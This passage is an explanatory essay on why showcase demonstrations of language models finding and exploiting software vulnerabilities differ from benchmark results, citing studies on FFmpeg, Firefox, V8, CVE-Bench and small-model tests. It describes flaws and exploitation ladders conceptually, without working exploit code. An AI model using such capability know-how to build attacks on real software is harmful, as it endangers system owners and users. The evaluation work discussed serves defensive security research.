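# Why demonstrations of language models' security skill often differ from systematic evaluation results

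## What a demonstration shows and what an evaluation measures

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text and code to produce more of both. When other software lets the model read files and run commands, the model can work as an agent, pursuing a goal over many steps and using the result of each step to choose the next. Google's Big Sleep agent reported previously unknown security flaws in real programs as early as 2024. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the published evidence, reports that by November 2026 agents had found, confirmed and patched flaws in real software without human intervention.

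Outsiders learn about language models' security skill from two kinds of evidence. A demonstration is one or a few attempts that somebody shows because they succeeded, such as an account of how an agent found a particular flaw in a browser. In a systematic evaluation, testers fix the tasks in advance, count every attempt and grade each one by a stated rule. The two often leave different impressions. Somebody who reads about a striking find may assume the skill is general, then see a similar model fail most of the tasks in a test. Sometimes the test gives the less accurate picture.

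### Flaws, exploits and tools

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to read data they should not see, change it, or stop the program from working. The CVE Program, an international effort to catalogue such flaws, calls these harms a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in its glossary, *Terminology*.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. FFmpeg decodes a video frame in pieces called slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each small block of the picture. The table uses 65,535, the highest number it can hold, to mark a block that no slice owns. Real frames contain only a handful of slices, so no real slice ever has that number. But an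 attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, one of which does. The decoder then treats an empty position next to that slice as part of it and writes data outside the memory it should use. The flaw had been in the code for 16 years when the model found it.

An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability, for instance to run the attacker's commands on somebody else's machine. Finding the FFmpeg flaw did not produce an exploit. The flaw lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues expected a working exploit to be hard to build. A video file that only crashes the decoder is a proof of concept, which shows that the flaw is real but not that anybody could use it to take control of a machine.

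Disclosed vulnerabilities have public identifiers called CVEs. CVE-2026-2796, for example, is a flaw in the Firefox browser, and *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an exploit for it. A vulnerability is a zero-day as long as the program's maintainer does not know about it. After disclosure, it is a one-day (some writers say N-day) while unpatched copies of the program remain in use. Opus 4.6 found flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla, the browser's maker, fixed in Firefox 148. They were zero-days until Mozilla learned of them, and one-days after the fix came out for anyone who had not updated. Testers have to distinguish the two because the published fix for a one-day points to the faulty lines.

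The fix is a patch, a change to the code that removes the vulnerability, and it can be tiny. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) collected 920 vulnerabilities from open-source projects. The median patch changed seven lines in one file, and the median project had about 613,000 lines.

Long before language models, security researchers automated part of the search for flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs until it fails. Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes open-source projects continuously and had found over 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025. Researchers have also fuzzed FFmpeg heavily, without generating the frame with 65,536 slices. Reverse engineering, another old skill, means working out what a program does from its code, often without the original source. For example, the owner of an electronic door lock can read the machine instructions inside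 it to learn how it checks the entry code. People often practise these skills in capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking puzzles with a checkable answer. The organisers plant a flaw and hide a secret string, the flag, behind it, and whoever submits the string has solved the puzzle.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, chooses what it sees and checks its output. The scaffold that Carlini and colleagues used places the model and the program under test in a container without internet access, then prompts the model with one paragraph to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model work in parallel on different files, starting with those the model has rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then reads each report and assesses whether the flaw is real and interesting.

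### Why success at one stage says little about the next

Security work starts with choosing where to look, then moves to detecting a flaw, confirming it, exploiting it and patching it, though a defender can skip the exploit. Choosing where to look narrows a project of perhaps two thousand files to a few. Detection produces a suspected flaw and its location. To confirm the flaw, somebody has to trigger it and show that it matters for security, which many crashes do not. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes sending Mozilla 112 reports from Opus 4.6, 22 of which turned out to be vulnerabilities. An exploit requires a failure that the attacker can control. A patch has to remove the cause without breaking the rest of the program.

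Much of the older research covers a single stage. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reviews 227 studies of detection, most of which treat it as a classification problem, typically deciding whether a given piece of code is vulnerable. A good score on that task doesn't show that the model could have found the code in a large project or acted on the answer.

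*CyberGym-E2E* measures several stages on the same vulnerabilities. In its patch-only setting, the agent receives an input that crashes the program and the log of the crash, and must write the fix. In the end-to-end setting, it receives only the code and the means to build it. It must find a vulnerability, produce a crashing input and write a patch that stops the crash and passes the project's own tests. Any real vulnerability counts, not just the one the testers had in mind. Each attempt was limited to $10 and 90 minutes. The first three models in the table ran on 615 tasks and the last three on all 920, each in its maker's own scaffold.

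| Model | Patches a flaw when given the crash | Produces a crash unaided | Finds, triggers and patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 24.9% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 58.5% | 30.2% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.6% | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% |

Among the three older models, Opus 4.5 was the best at patching and the worst at producing a crash, and GPT-5.2-Codex was the reverse. This is partly because Opus 4.5 is expensive to run, and more than half of its attempts hit the $10 limit. Without the limit it completed 34.1% of the end-to-end tasks, still far below its 82.3% for patching. The newer models patch only slightly better than Opus 4.5, but they are much better at finding flaws to patch. A demonstration in which a model fixes a flaw it has been given would therefore have looked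 much the same for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 completed the whole job more than three times as often.

Exploiting a vulnerability is a further step after finding it. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the Firefox vulnerabilities it had found and asked it to write exploits for them. In several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, it produced two exploits, and they worked only in a test version of the browser from which the researchers had removed some security features. Ben Asher and colleagues write that "Claude is much better at finding these bugs than it is at exploiting them."

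*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploitation into a ladder of 16 capabilities. It tests agents on 41 one-days (already patched flaws) in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and gives them the patch for each, so reaching the faulty lines is mostly a matter of reading. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 reached them in all 41 cases and triggered the flaw in 24. In 12, it gained some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage, but it never got past that barrier. None of the eight publicly available models ran code of its own choosing in the standard set-up, while Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners, did so for 18 of the 41. A language model can therefore reach the upper rungs, but a model's ability to crash V8 is a poor guide to whether it can reach them.

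### "At least once" and "at this rate"

A demonstration shows that a system completed a task at least once, while a systematic evaluation measures how often the system succeeds at that kind of task. The two results can therefore differ without either being wrong.

Suppose a team tests an agent on 200 programs, each with one vulnerability that the team knows about and the agent does not. The agent gets one attempt at each program and finds six of the vulnerabilities, a success rate of 3%. One is a subtle flaw in a popular photo library, which the agent found without help, and the team publishes an account of that run with every step the agent took. The account and the success rate are both accurate, but someone who reads only the account cannot tell whether the agent found six flaws or 120, because the team could have published the same account in either case.

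One verified case is enough to refute the claim that no language model can find a certain kind of flaw, however many attempts fail elsewhere. Whether a person needs a demonstration or a success rate depends on what they have to decide. An attacker who can try 200 programs and wants a way into any one of them will be content with six successes. The maintainer of one particular program wants to know how likely the agent is to find the flaw in hers, and may not think a 3% chance worth the trouble. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) argues that a report with a count of candidate flaws and a few examples can demonstrate a capability, but cannot establish that using the system is worth the cost. Establishing that also requires the number of attempts, targets or reports from which the successes shown were drawn.

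Rates can also mislead. Evaluators often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which can be much higher than the probability that all of them do. Lee and Brumley similarly credit a model with everything it achieved in any of three runs, because they wanted to know the most it could do. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests office work rather than security, the best agent succeeded in at least one of three runs on 84.0% of the 94 tasks and in all three on 50.0%.

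An average over single runs also hides how consistently an agent solves each task. Two agents can each succeed in half of their runs, even if one solves the same half of the tasks every time and the other solves every task half the time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish them with a consistency score. If p is the share of runs in which an agent solves a given task, the task scores (2p − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always or never succeeds and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The first agent's average score over all tasks is therefore 1, and the second's is 0. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

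A success rate can also mislead when it is applied to a different kind of task. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tested six systems on 132 business-logic vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in an application's own rules, such as a shop paying out the same refund twice. Even though each system could succeed in any of several settings, none succeeded on 69 of the vulnerabilities, and all six succeeded on only two. The systems did better than average on flaws in who may access what, and worse on flaws that could be found only by understanding what the application was for. A rate from *CyberGym-E2E*, whose flaws all cause a crash, would be a poor guide to performance on business-logic flaws.

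### Five places where the two can differ

When a demonstration and an evaluation seem to disagree about the same skill, the cause is usually one or more of five differences. The problem may have been easier in one case, because the agent had only a short piece of code to read or somebody had already picked the right file. The system may have been stronger, with a newer model, a better scaffold or a larger budget. A human may have steered the agent by choosing the target, providing context or hints, intervening along the way or choosing among the outputs. Somebody may then have selected which results to publish. The grading may also have differed, since a crash, a plausible report and a fix that a maintainer accepts are very different standards of success.

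Evaluation results can be higher or lower than a demonstration suggests. They depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, and a test with a small budget can understate a model's ability. When Shi and colleagues lifted the $10 limit for Opus 4.6, its end-to-end score rose from 37.9% to 62.6%. A test can also be too easy to show how much better a strong model is. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure what it could do. Anthropic had demonstrated the model on real zero-days instead, and for a few weeks those demonstrations were better evidence of its abilities than any public score.

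## An early case: Codex and reverse engineering in 2022

*Pop Quiz! Can a Large Language Model Help With Reverse Engineering?* (Pearce, Tan and colleagues, 2022) reports both informal trials and a systematic test of the same language model. The trials looked more promising than the test results, and a newer model cannot explain the difference. The model was a version of Codex, which OpenAI had trained on large amounts of public code. (OpenAI later reused the name for much stronger models, such as GPT-5.2-Codex.) The original Codex could not run programs or use tools. It read up to about 4,000 tokens, or word fragments, and continued the text.

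### Trials on two short programs

The researchers wrote two short programs in C. One is a server that waits for a client to send the name of a folder and then deletes the files in it, as ransomware might. The other is a PID controller, a standard industrial algorithm that keeps a quantity such as temperature near a target. It adds up three corrections, each weighted by its own constant, based on the current error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing.

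For each question, the researchers pasted the whole program into the prompt and judged the answer right, wrong or somewhere in between. They then repeated the exercise on versions that were harder to read. For one version, they replaced the names of variables and functions with random strings. For another, they compiled the program and ran it through Ghidra, a decompiler, which turns machine instructions back into rough C code. This removed the variable names but kept the function names. For a third, they stripped the compiled program before decompiling it, which removed the function names too. Reverse engineers often receive software that has been stripped this way.

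| Version of the code | Server: right / wrong / doubtful | PID controller: right / wrong / doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Original source | 6 / 1 / 0 | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| Random names | 5 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 3 / 1 |
| Decompiled | 2 / 2 / 3 | 5 / 2 / 0 |
| Stripped and decompiled | 2 / 3 / 0 | 2 / 5 / 0 |

Codex answered nine of 11 questions correctly when given the original source. Asked what the server was for, it answered, "It is a server that can delete files in a directory." It got only four of 12 right on the stripped code, where it answered the same question with "To create a backdoor on the victim's machine." The questions varied between versions, so the tallies are only roughly comparable. Codex probably did well on the decompiled controller partly because two function names, `pid_init` and `pid_update`, survived decompilation.

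All four correct answers on stripped code were to questions that revealed what the program did. For the server, the researchers asked whether any function deleted files, and which variable held the folder to delete from. For the controller, they asked whether it was true that the code implemented a PID controller, then whether it was true that it did not. Codex answered both correctly, and the researchers took this as further confirmation that it had recognised the program. When they asked an open-ended question about what the stripped controller was for, Codex answered that the code printed the values of a cubic function.

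Codex did worst on questions about features the code did not have. The researchers asked whether the controller limited its output and whether it guarded against the accumulated error growing too large. The controller did neither. Codex got one of eight answers right when asked both questions about each of four versions of the code, and it usually made up a value for the missing feature.

### The test

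Pearce and colleagues wrote that they could not draw a general conclusion from these trials, partly because judging the marginal answers was subjective. They therefore built a test from 19 program templates: eight small security-related programs, six industrial algorithms and five pieces of real malware. They generated many versions of the templates by randomising names and values or compiling and decompiling the code, and recorded the correct answers as they went.

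Most were true-or-false questions. For the 14 programs they had written themselves, the researchers drew up 18 statements about what a program might do, such as deleting files or implementing a particular encryption method. They gave the model each statement in a plain form ("The code above does ...") and a negated form ("The code above does not ..."). For the malware, they compared the model's answers with the output of capa, a tool that detects what a program can do.

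The researchers asked Codex short-answer questions about 110 versions of each program, with anything from none to all of the names and values randomised. Codex had to give particular variables and values from the server and the controller, or state the program's purpose in one sentence. It did worse as more of the names and values were randomised, most of all on the purpose question. Its accuracy on true/false questions about the same programs showed no clear trend. The published total for this part seems to combine both kinds of question.

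| Part of the test | Questions | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning the model's settings (true/false, PID controller only) | 51,840 | 28,630 | 55.2% |
| Purpose of the researchers' own programs (true/false) | 50,400 | 25,048 | 49.7% |
| Real malware (true/false) | 4,320 | 2,036 | 47.1% |
| Increasing randomisation (short-answer and true/false) | 29,700 | 17,040 | 57.4% |
| All | 136,260 | 72,754 | 53.4% |

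The overall figure is hard to interpret because over a third of the questions come from tuning, in which the researchers tried 36 combinations of settings on a single program. The 49.7% figure is more informative because it covers 14 programs at the chosen settings.

Guessing would produce a score near 50% on paired questions. Suppose a model ignores the code and answers "true" with probability p. If the program has the capability in question, the model gets the plain question right with probability p and the negated one with probability 1 − p. If the program lacks the capability, these probabilities swap. In both cases the model averages p + (1 − p) = 1 right answer per pair, or 50%, whether it always answers "true", always answers "false" or picks at random.

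Without the negated questions, Codex would sometimes have looked much better. Given the original source of a program that lists the contents of a folder, Codex got 140 of 180 plain questions right (78%) but only 72 of 180 negated ones (40%). It was right nine times out of ten when asked whether the program implemented AES, a common encryption method, but only twice out of ten when asked whether the program did *not* implement AES. It had mostly answered "false" to both, which is a contradiction. Since a small program does few of the 18 things on the list, a model that usually answers "false" will score well on plain questions.

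But Codex also had real successes that can't be seen in the average of 49.7%. One program computes MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint. Even after stripping, Codex recognised this nine times out of ten on both the plain and the negated question. Elsewhere it was consistently wrong. Another program is a finite impulse response (FIR) filter, which processes a signal by taking a weighted sum of its recent values. Codex was asked ten times whether the filter's original source implemented a PID controller, and was right once. It was never right on the negated question, or on either question for the stripped version.

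This undermines the check in the trials, where Codex correctly answered both forms of the question about the stripped controller. A model that mistakes a filter for a PID controller would also pass that check, because the trials did not include a program for which the right answer was no.

### What changed between the trials and the test

In the trials, the researchers could change their approach after seeing Codex's answers. They first asked the seven questions about the server's source code at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At the higher setting, only two answers were right and one was meaningless Russian, so they continued with the lower setting. When Codex misdescribed the messages that the decompiled server accepts, they reworded the question three times, until the answer named both commands and got one of them nearly right. In the test,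 by contrast, a program generated the questions from fixed wording. The researchers did keep one kind of help, a hint at the start of short-answer questions, such as that the code was a PID controller, because Codex had done better with one.

The range of programs and questions probably mattered more. The test covered 19 programs instead of two, and most of its true/false questions were about things the program did not do. The trials had included few such questions, and Codex had got nearly all of them wrong. Someone who already knows what a program does will naturally ask about what it does. The test was closer to the situation of a reverse engineer with an unknown file, who has to rule out many possibilities.

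Grading also became stricter, sometimes unfairly. In the trials, the researchers accepted "To remove files in a directory" as the purpose of the server with random names. In the test, an automatic grader searched the answer for the word "delete" and would have rejected that sentence. The original source has a function called `del_in_dir`, but once the names are randomized, the remaining clue is a call to the standard function `remove`. Some of the decline on the purpose question may therefore have come from the grader rejecting synonyms.

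### Did the quiz format understate the model?

There is good evidence that the question format affected the scores. On the original source of the FIR filter, Codex got one answer in 20 right when the questions mentioned "a PID controller" and 14 in 20 when they spelled out "a classic Proportional-Integral-Derivative (PID) controller". Codex also had to answer immediately, without running the program or working through it in steps. It may have had trouble with negation, separate from any trouble understanding code.

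Pearce and colleagues also found signs of ability that the quiz did not measure. They used a related OpenAI model, which turns code into a list of numbers, to compare the source of 279 functions with their decompiled versions. With the original names available, a function was generally much closer to its own decompiled version than to any other. After stripping, the pattern was much weaker but still visible, so the model was not relying on names alone.

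The format explains only some of the failures. Codex also failed plain questions without any negation, as with the filter, and its answers to open questions in the trials got worse once the names were removed. Its sensitivity to wording was also a practical problem, because someone who does not know what a program does cannot tell which wording will produce the right answer. The test probably understated what an expert could have got from Codex with well-chosen questions, but it was a fairer measure of how much Codex could help someone facing an unfamiliar program. Pearce and colleagues concluded that such models were "not yet ready for zero-shot reverse engineering", where "zero-shot" means without training for the task.

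### Reverse engineering in 2026

That conclusion is out of date for the strongest models, but results still vary a great deal with the task. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) is the closest to the 2022 format, since the model receives decompiled code in a prompt and has no tools. It introduces BinDeObfBench, a benchmark of obfuscated programs, meaning programs rewritten to be harder to read without changing what they do, for instance by adding branches that never run. The model has to restore a clear version. The nine models tested are old by now and include GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

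Their output was much easier to read, but no closer in meaning to the original. In one comparison, DeepSeek-R1 cut a standard measure of reading effort by two thirds, but its output scored 69.7% for preserving meaning, against 71.7% for the obfuscated code. Obfuscated code does exactly what the original does, so a perfect measure would have scored it 100%. This measure is only approximate, and a two-point gap is little evidence of a real difference. Still, a tidy rewrite like this would look convincing in a demonstration whether or not it was correct. Unlike Codex, DeepSeek-R1 hardly depended on names, scoring 70.1% with them and 69.7% without.

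*When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) notes that researchers mostly evaluate language-model decompilers on highly constrained benchmarks. *REBENCH* (2026) draws on 96 software projects instead and reports that models still have difficulty with stripped programs.

In other tests, agents use disassemblers, decompilers and debuggers, and succeed if the program accepts their answer. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) uses CrackMes, small programs built as exercises that accept only the right password, file or serial number. When the task was to write a serial number generator, the grader tried it on hidden usernames, so an agent could not pass by copying one working example. Agents had five minutes per program. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 12 programs generated from templates for the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven and Kimi K2 five. On eight CrackMes published by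 other people, the same models solved three, two and one respectively, even though solutions to these may be online. The published programs were messier and used less familiar formats. In some failures, agents found the code that checks the password but ran out of time because they kept exploring instead of submitting an answer.

In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on 88 capture-the-flag challenges from two collections. Opus 4.7, the best of nine models, solved 93% of the easier picoCTF challenges and 48% of the harder NYU-CTF ones, or 62% overall. Memory may have helped with the easier set, because models could reproduce some picoCTF flags from the description alone. They showed little sign of this on NYU-CTF. Memory was not the whole explanation, because models still solved most of the challenges they had solved before when Benkraouda and colleagues renamed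 or reworded them. When agents failed hard challenges, they typically mapped the program's structure and then got stuck working out what the code did. Giving Opus 4.7 a larger budget on challenges it had failed led to a solution in only 14% of those cases.

The best agents now match skilled people on small programs. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave nine models two programs that 48 people had already analysed for a study of human and model teams. Another language model graded the written explanations against seven points a full account should contain, and agreed with human graders 94.5% of the time. On one program, the ten best people averaged 6.7 points, GPT-5.5 Pro 6.8, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 6.6 each. On the other, the people averaged 5.5 and the three models 6.0 to 6.2. These three models were four to seven times faster than the people. The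 other six did worse, and two of them scored zero in every attempt at the first program.

As in 2022, the way testers present the code can hide a model's ability. Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, averaged 3.2 points on the first program when it had to fetch functions one at a time through a tool. When Doria and colleagues put the whole decompiled program in the prompt, it averaged 6.8, about as high as the best people scored. The strongest models showed no clear gain from having the whole program in the prompt.

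This comparison has a fixed marking scheme, five attempts per model and a human baseline, but like the trials of 2022, it rests on two short programs. The programs had been public for some time, so the models may have seen their source code in training. Real software is often far larger. Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real program files and found that 39% of those from Windows applications would not fit into a prompt of a million tokens, compared with 2% of those that come with Linux. To analyse the larger files, an agent has to choose which parts to read and remember what it has learned from them, and the two short programs hardly tested these skills.

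## Easier problems: isolated code, hints and chosen targets

An agent looking for a flaw in a large program first has to choose what to read. Whoever prepares a demonstration can do this and other hard parts of the work beforehand, sometimes without meaning to. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file server with a function that builds a file path from text sent by a user. An attacker can use such a function to read files outside the shared folder, which security engineers call path traversal.

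Suppose the server has 40,000 functions and only one has the flaw. An agent that starts from the code alone has to work out which functions handle users' text, follow that text through the program, and rule out many places that look suspicious but are safe. If a researcher gives the agent only the right file, it has perhaps 20 functions to check. If she gives it only the right function, it just has to judge whether that function is safe. If she adds that the function mishandles file paths, the agent doesn't have to identify the type of flaw. And if the project disclosed the flaw last year, the agent may not need to analyse anything, because the explanation may have been in the model's training data or the agent can look it up. The agent's final report could be the same in all these cases.

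The type of flaw also affects how hard the problem is. Path traversal is common, and the vulnerable code often looks much the same across programs, so a model's training data will contain many examples. It will contain fewer examples of a flaw that depends on an unusual sequence of events.

Easier tasks are legitimate, since developers normally fix bugs with the help of a report. Many systematic evaluations give similar help. Among the benchmarks compared by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, one supplies hints about the file and line, another an input that crashes the program, and others a written description of the flaw. *CyberGym* (2025) and *BountyBench* (2025) both have difficulty levels that depend on how much information the agent receives. *BountyBench* uses 40 flaws that had earned their finders a reward. The agents tested on it had trouble detecting unknown flaws but did well at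 exploiting and patching flaws.

### GPT-4 and 15 disclosed vulnerabilities

Fang, Bindu and colleagues measured how much a description of a vulnerability helps an agent exploit it in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). They built an agent around GPT-4 in 91 lines of code and gave it a terminal, a web browser, web search, and tools for writing and running programs. They collected 15 vulnerabilities in open-source software, mostly web applications, keeping only those they could reproduce. The agent had five attempts at each, and they checked the results by hand.

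When the agent could read the CVE description, it exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities (87%) at least once, and 40% of its individual attempts succeeded. Without the descriptions, it exploited one of the 15 (7%). Nine other models and two ordinary vulnerability scanners exploited none, even with the descriptions, although the scanners could not test for some of these types of flaws.

Without a description, GPT-4 identified the right vulnerability in a third of the cases but could exploit only one of those. It typically tried variations of one type of attack rather than switching to another. It also didn't search longer to make up for the missing description, taking 21 steps on average compared with 24 when it had one.

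The security researcher Chris Rohlf disputed the conclusion that GPT-4 could exploit vulnerabilities by itself (*No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, 2024). He pointed out that 15 vulnerabilities were a tiny sample of the thousands reported each year, and suspected that choosing flaws that were easy to reproduce had made the results misleading. He found public exploits for 11 of the 15, mostly a few lines long, through links in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The agent could search the web, so it might have found and adapted these exploits. Rohlf considered that useful automation, but not evidence that GPT-4 could write exploits. When he gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, it failed, because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained. He could not check what the agent had done, because Fang and colleagues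 had not released their prompts, code or outputs.

Fang and colleagues had already given partial answers in the original paper. They noted that 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities became public after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ended. The agent exploited nine of those 11 (82%), so it could not have been relying on memory alone. The researchers withheld the prompts because OpenAI had asked them to, but they offered to share them on request. The Stack, a technology news site that covered the dispute, contacted the lead author but received no reply.

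The 82% figure answers the objection about memory but not the one about web search, because an agent with web access can read an exploit published yesterday. The fall from 87% to 7% doesn't settle the matter either, because a CVE description both explains the flaw and supplies search terms. A test with the description but no web search would have separated these two effects, and a log of the agent's searches would have shown how often it used somebody else's exploit. Rohlf showed only that the agent could have copied exploits, and his own trial covered a single flaw.

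Whether an agent can write an exploit itself or only use a public one matters less to the owner of an unpatched server. Attackers can search the web too, so an agent that reliably turns public exploits into working attacks is a threat either way.

### What later tests found

The same research group later addressed both the missing descriptions and the choice of vulnerabilities in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024). They used a planning agent that could assign specialised agents to different types of flaw. On 14 vulnerabilities without descriptions, this team of agents did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier agents.

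For *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) considered all CVEs from a six-week period in 2024 and kept the 40 critical flaws in open-source web applications that they could reproduce. Keeping only reproducible flaws still favours easier cases, but a fixed period leaves less room for choice. Agents based on GPT-4o, a newer model than the one in the 2024 study, exploited up to 25% of the vulnerabilities with a description and 13% without, given five attempts at each. Kang (2025), who worked on both studies, gave figures of about 15% and 10% in a talk and described the fixed dates as a way to avoid sampling bias.

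These numbers vary, but all are far below 87%. The scores may even have been too high. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that applying a checklist for agent tests to CVE-Bench reduced its overestimate of performance by 33%. The agents differed from the 2024 one, so the choice of vulnerabilities may not explain the whole gap, but the original 15 were probably easier than usual.

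A description can also lead an agent to a harder problem. AutoGPT, one of the agents tested, exploited more applications without descriptions than with them. In one case, the description concerned a flaw in a payroll page, but Zhu and colleagues found that the application's login form had a similar flaw that was easier to find and exploit.

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that are free to download or widely available on a later version of CVE-Bench. Its results for a simple agent show how the effect of a description depends on the number of attempts.

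| Model | No description: one attempt | No description: best of 16 | With description: one attempt | With description: best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.0% | 15.0% | 16.9% | 27.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.3% | 20.0% | 26.1% | 37.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.4% | 17.5% | 15.8% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 27.5% |

The description adds between two and eight percentage points with one attempt, and between 12 and 18 with 16 attempts. More attempts help an agent that knows what it is trying to do, but hardly help one that is looking in the wrong place. A published success in which the agent was given a description of the flaw may therefore depend heavily on how many attempts it had.

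Stronger models need the description much less on these tasks. In early 2026, OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 original tasks without descriptions or access to the applications' source code. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 90% of its attempts. OpenAI's experts considered these vulnerabilities relatively straightforward, and by then they had been public for more than a year and a half, so they could have been in the training data.

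CWE-bench avoids that problem because its makers planted new vulnerabilities in real open-source projects. The agent receives the code and a description of what the system has to withstand, but not the type, location or number of the flaws. It has an hour to find and fix them without internet access. The fix must block the testers' exploits and leave the program working. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 11 agents, succeeded in 67% of its attempts and solved 79% of the 250 tasks at least once in four attempts. Although the agents had the advantage of knowing that there was something to find, by November 2026 the best of them could both find and fix most flaws of this kind.

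The best agents' scores still varied by type of flaw, from 58% for mistakes about which requests a program should trust to almost 80% for mistakes in handling secrets and encryption.

Models have also become better at exploiting disclosed vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox patches and, without access to the Windows source code, from eight of 21 patches to the core of Windows. A patch is a more precise hint than a CVE description, so these results don't test whether the model can find vulnerabilities itself. But Rohlf's 2024 judgement that there was little evidence of models exploiting complex flaws no longer holds for the strongest models.

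### Small models and two famous flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview with examples of vulnerabilities the model had found in widely used software, including two in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, responded by testing whether much cheaper models could recognise the same flaws. Fort, its founder and chief scientist, published the results in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*.

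The FreeBSD flaw is a buffer overflow, one of the oldest and most common types. A function copies data from a network message into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it fits. AISLE gave eight models this function on its own, told them that the function handled network data, and asked about security flaws. Each model answered once, without tools. All eight found the overflow, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time.

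The OpenBSD flaw is subtler. It involves numbers that wrap around after reaching their maximum, so comparing two of them can give the wrong answer. The models' grades on it ranged from A+ to F. Only GPT-OSS-120b gave the whole explanation, although Kimi K2 came close. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, described the OpenBSD code as robust.

After publication, a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw when he gave it the patched code. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both the unpatched and patched code.

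| Model | Right on vulnerable FreeBSD code | Right on patched FreeBSD code | Grade on OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |

Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in every run. The other models found the flaw every time it was there, but each also reported it in at least one run when it was gone. The most common reason given in these false reports was that the length of the data could be negative, which is impossible in this program.

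This makes the original eight out of eight much less impressive. A program that labelled everything "vulnerable" would have scored the same. The six models raised false alarms in 12 of their 18 runs on patched code. At that rate, in a project with 10,000 functions, only one of them flawed, the models would flag that one and about 6,700 safe ones. The real figure would probably be lower, because a newly patched function looks very much like a vulnerable one. But most of the work in a large project is dismissing safe code, which the first test didn't include.

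In another test, AISLE gave more than 25 models a short Java program that seems to put a user's text straight into a database query but actually discards the text and uses a harmless constant. Using the text would have allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of the command. Many large models reported that the program was vulnerable, while GPT-OSS-20b and several others traced the data correctly. One example is not enough to rank the models, but it shows that a model can report a common type of flaw without checking that it is present.

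### What a scaffold can supply

Readers soon objected that AISLE had removed the hardest part of the job. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the remaining task to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone who attacks systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses), also criticized the prompt for the OpenBSD flaw. In it, AISLE asked the models to consider what happens when the numbers wrap around, which is the key to the flaw.

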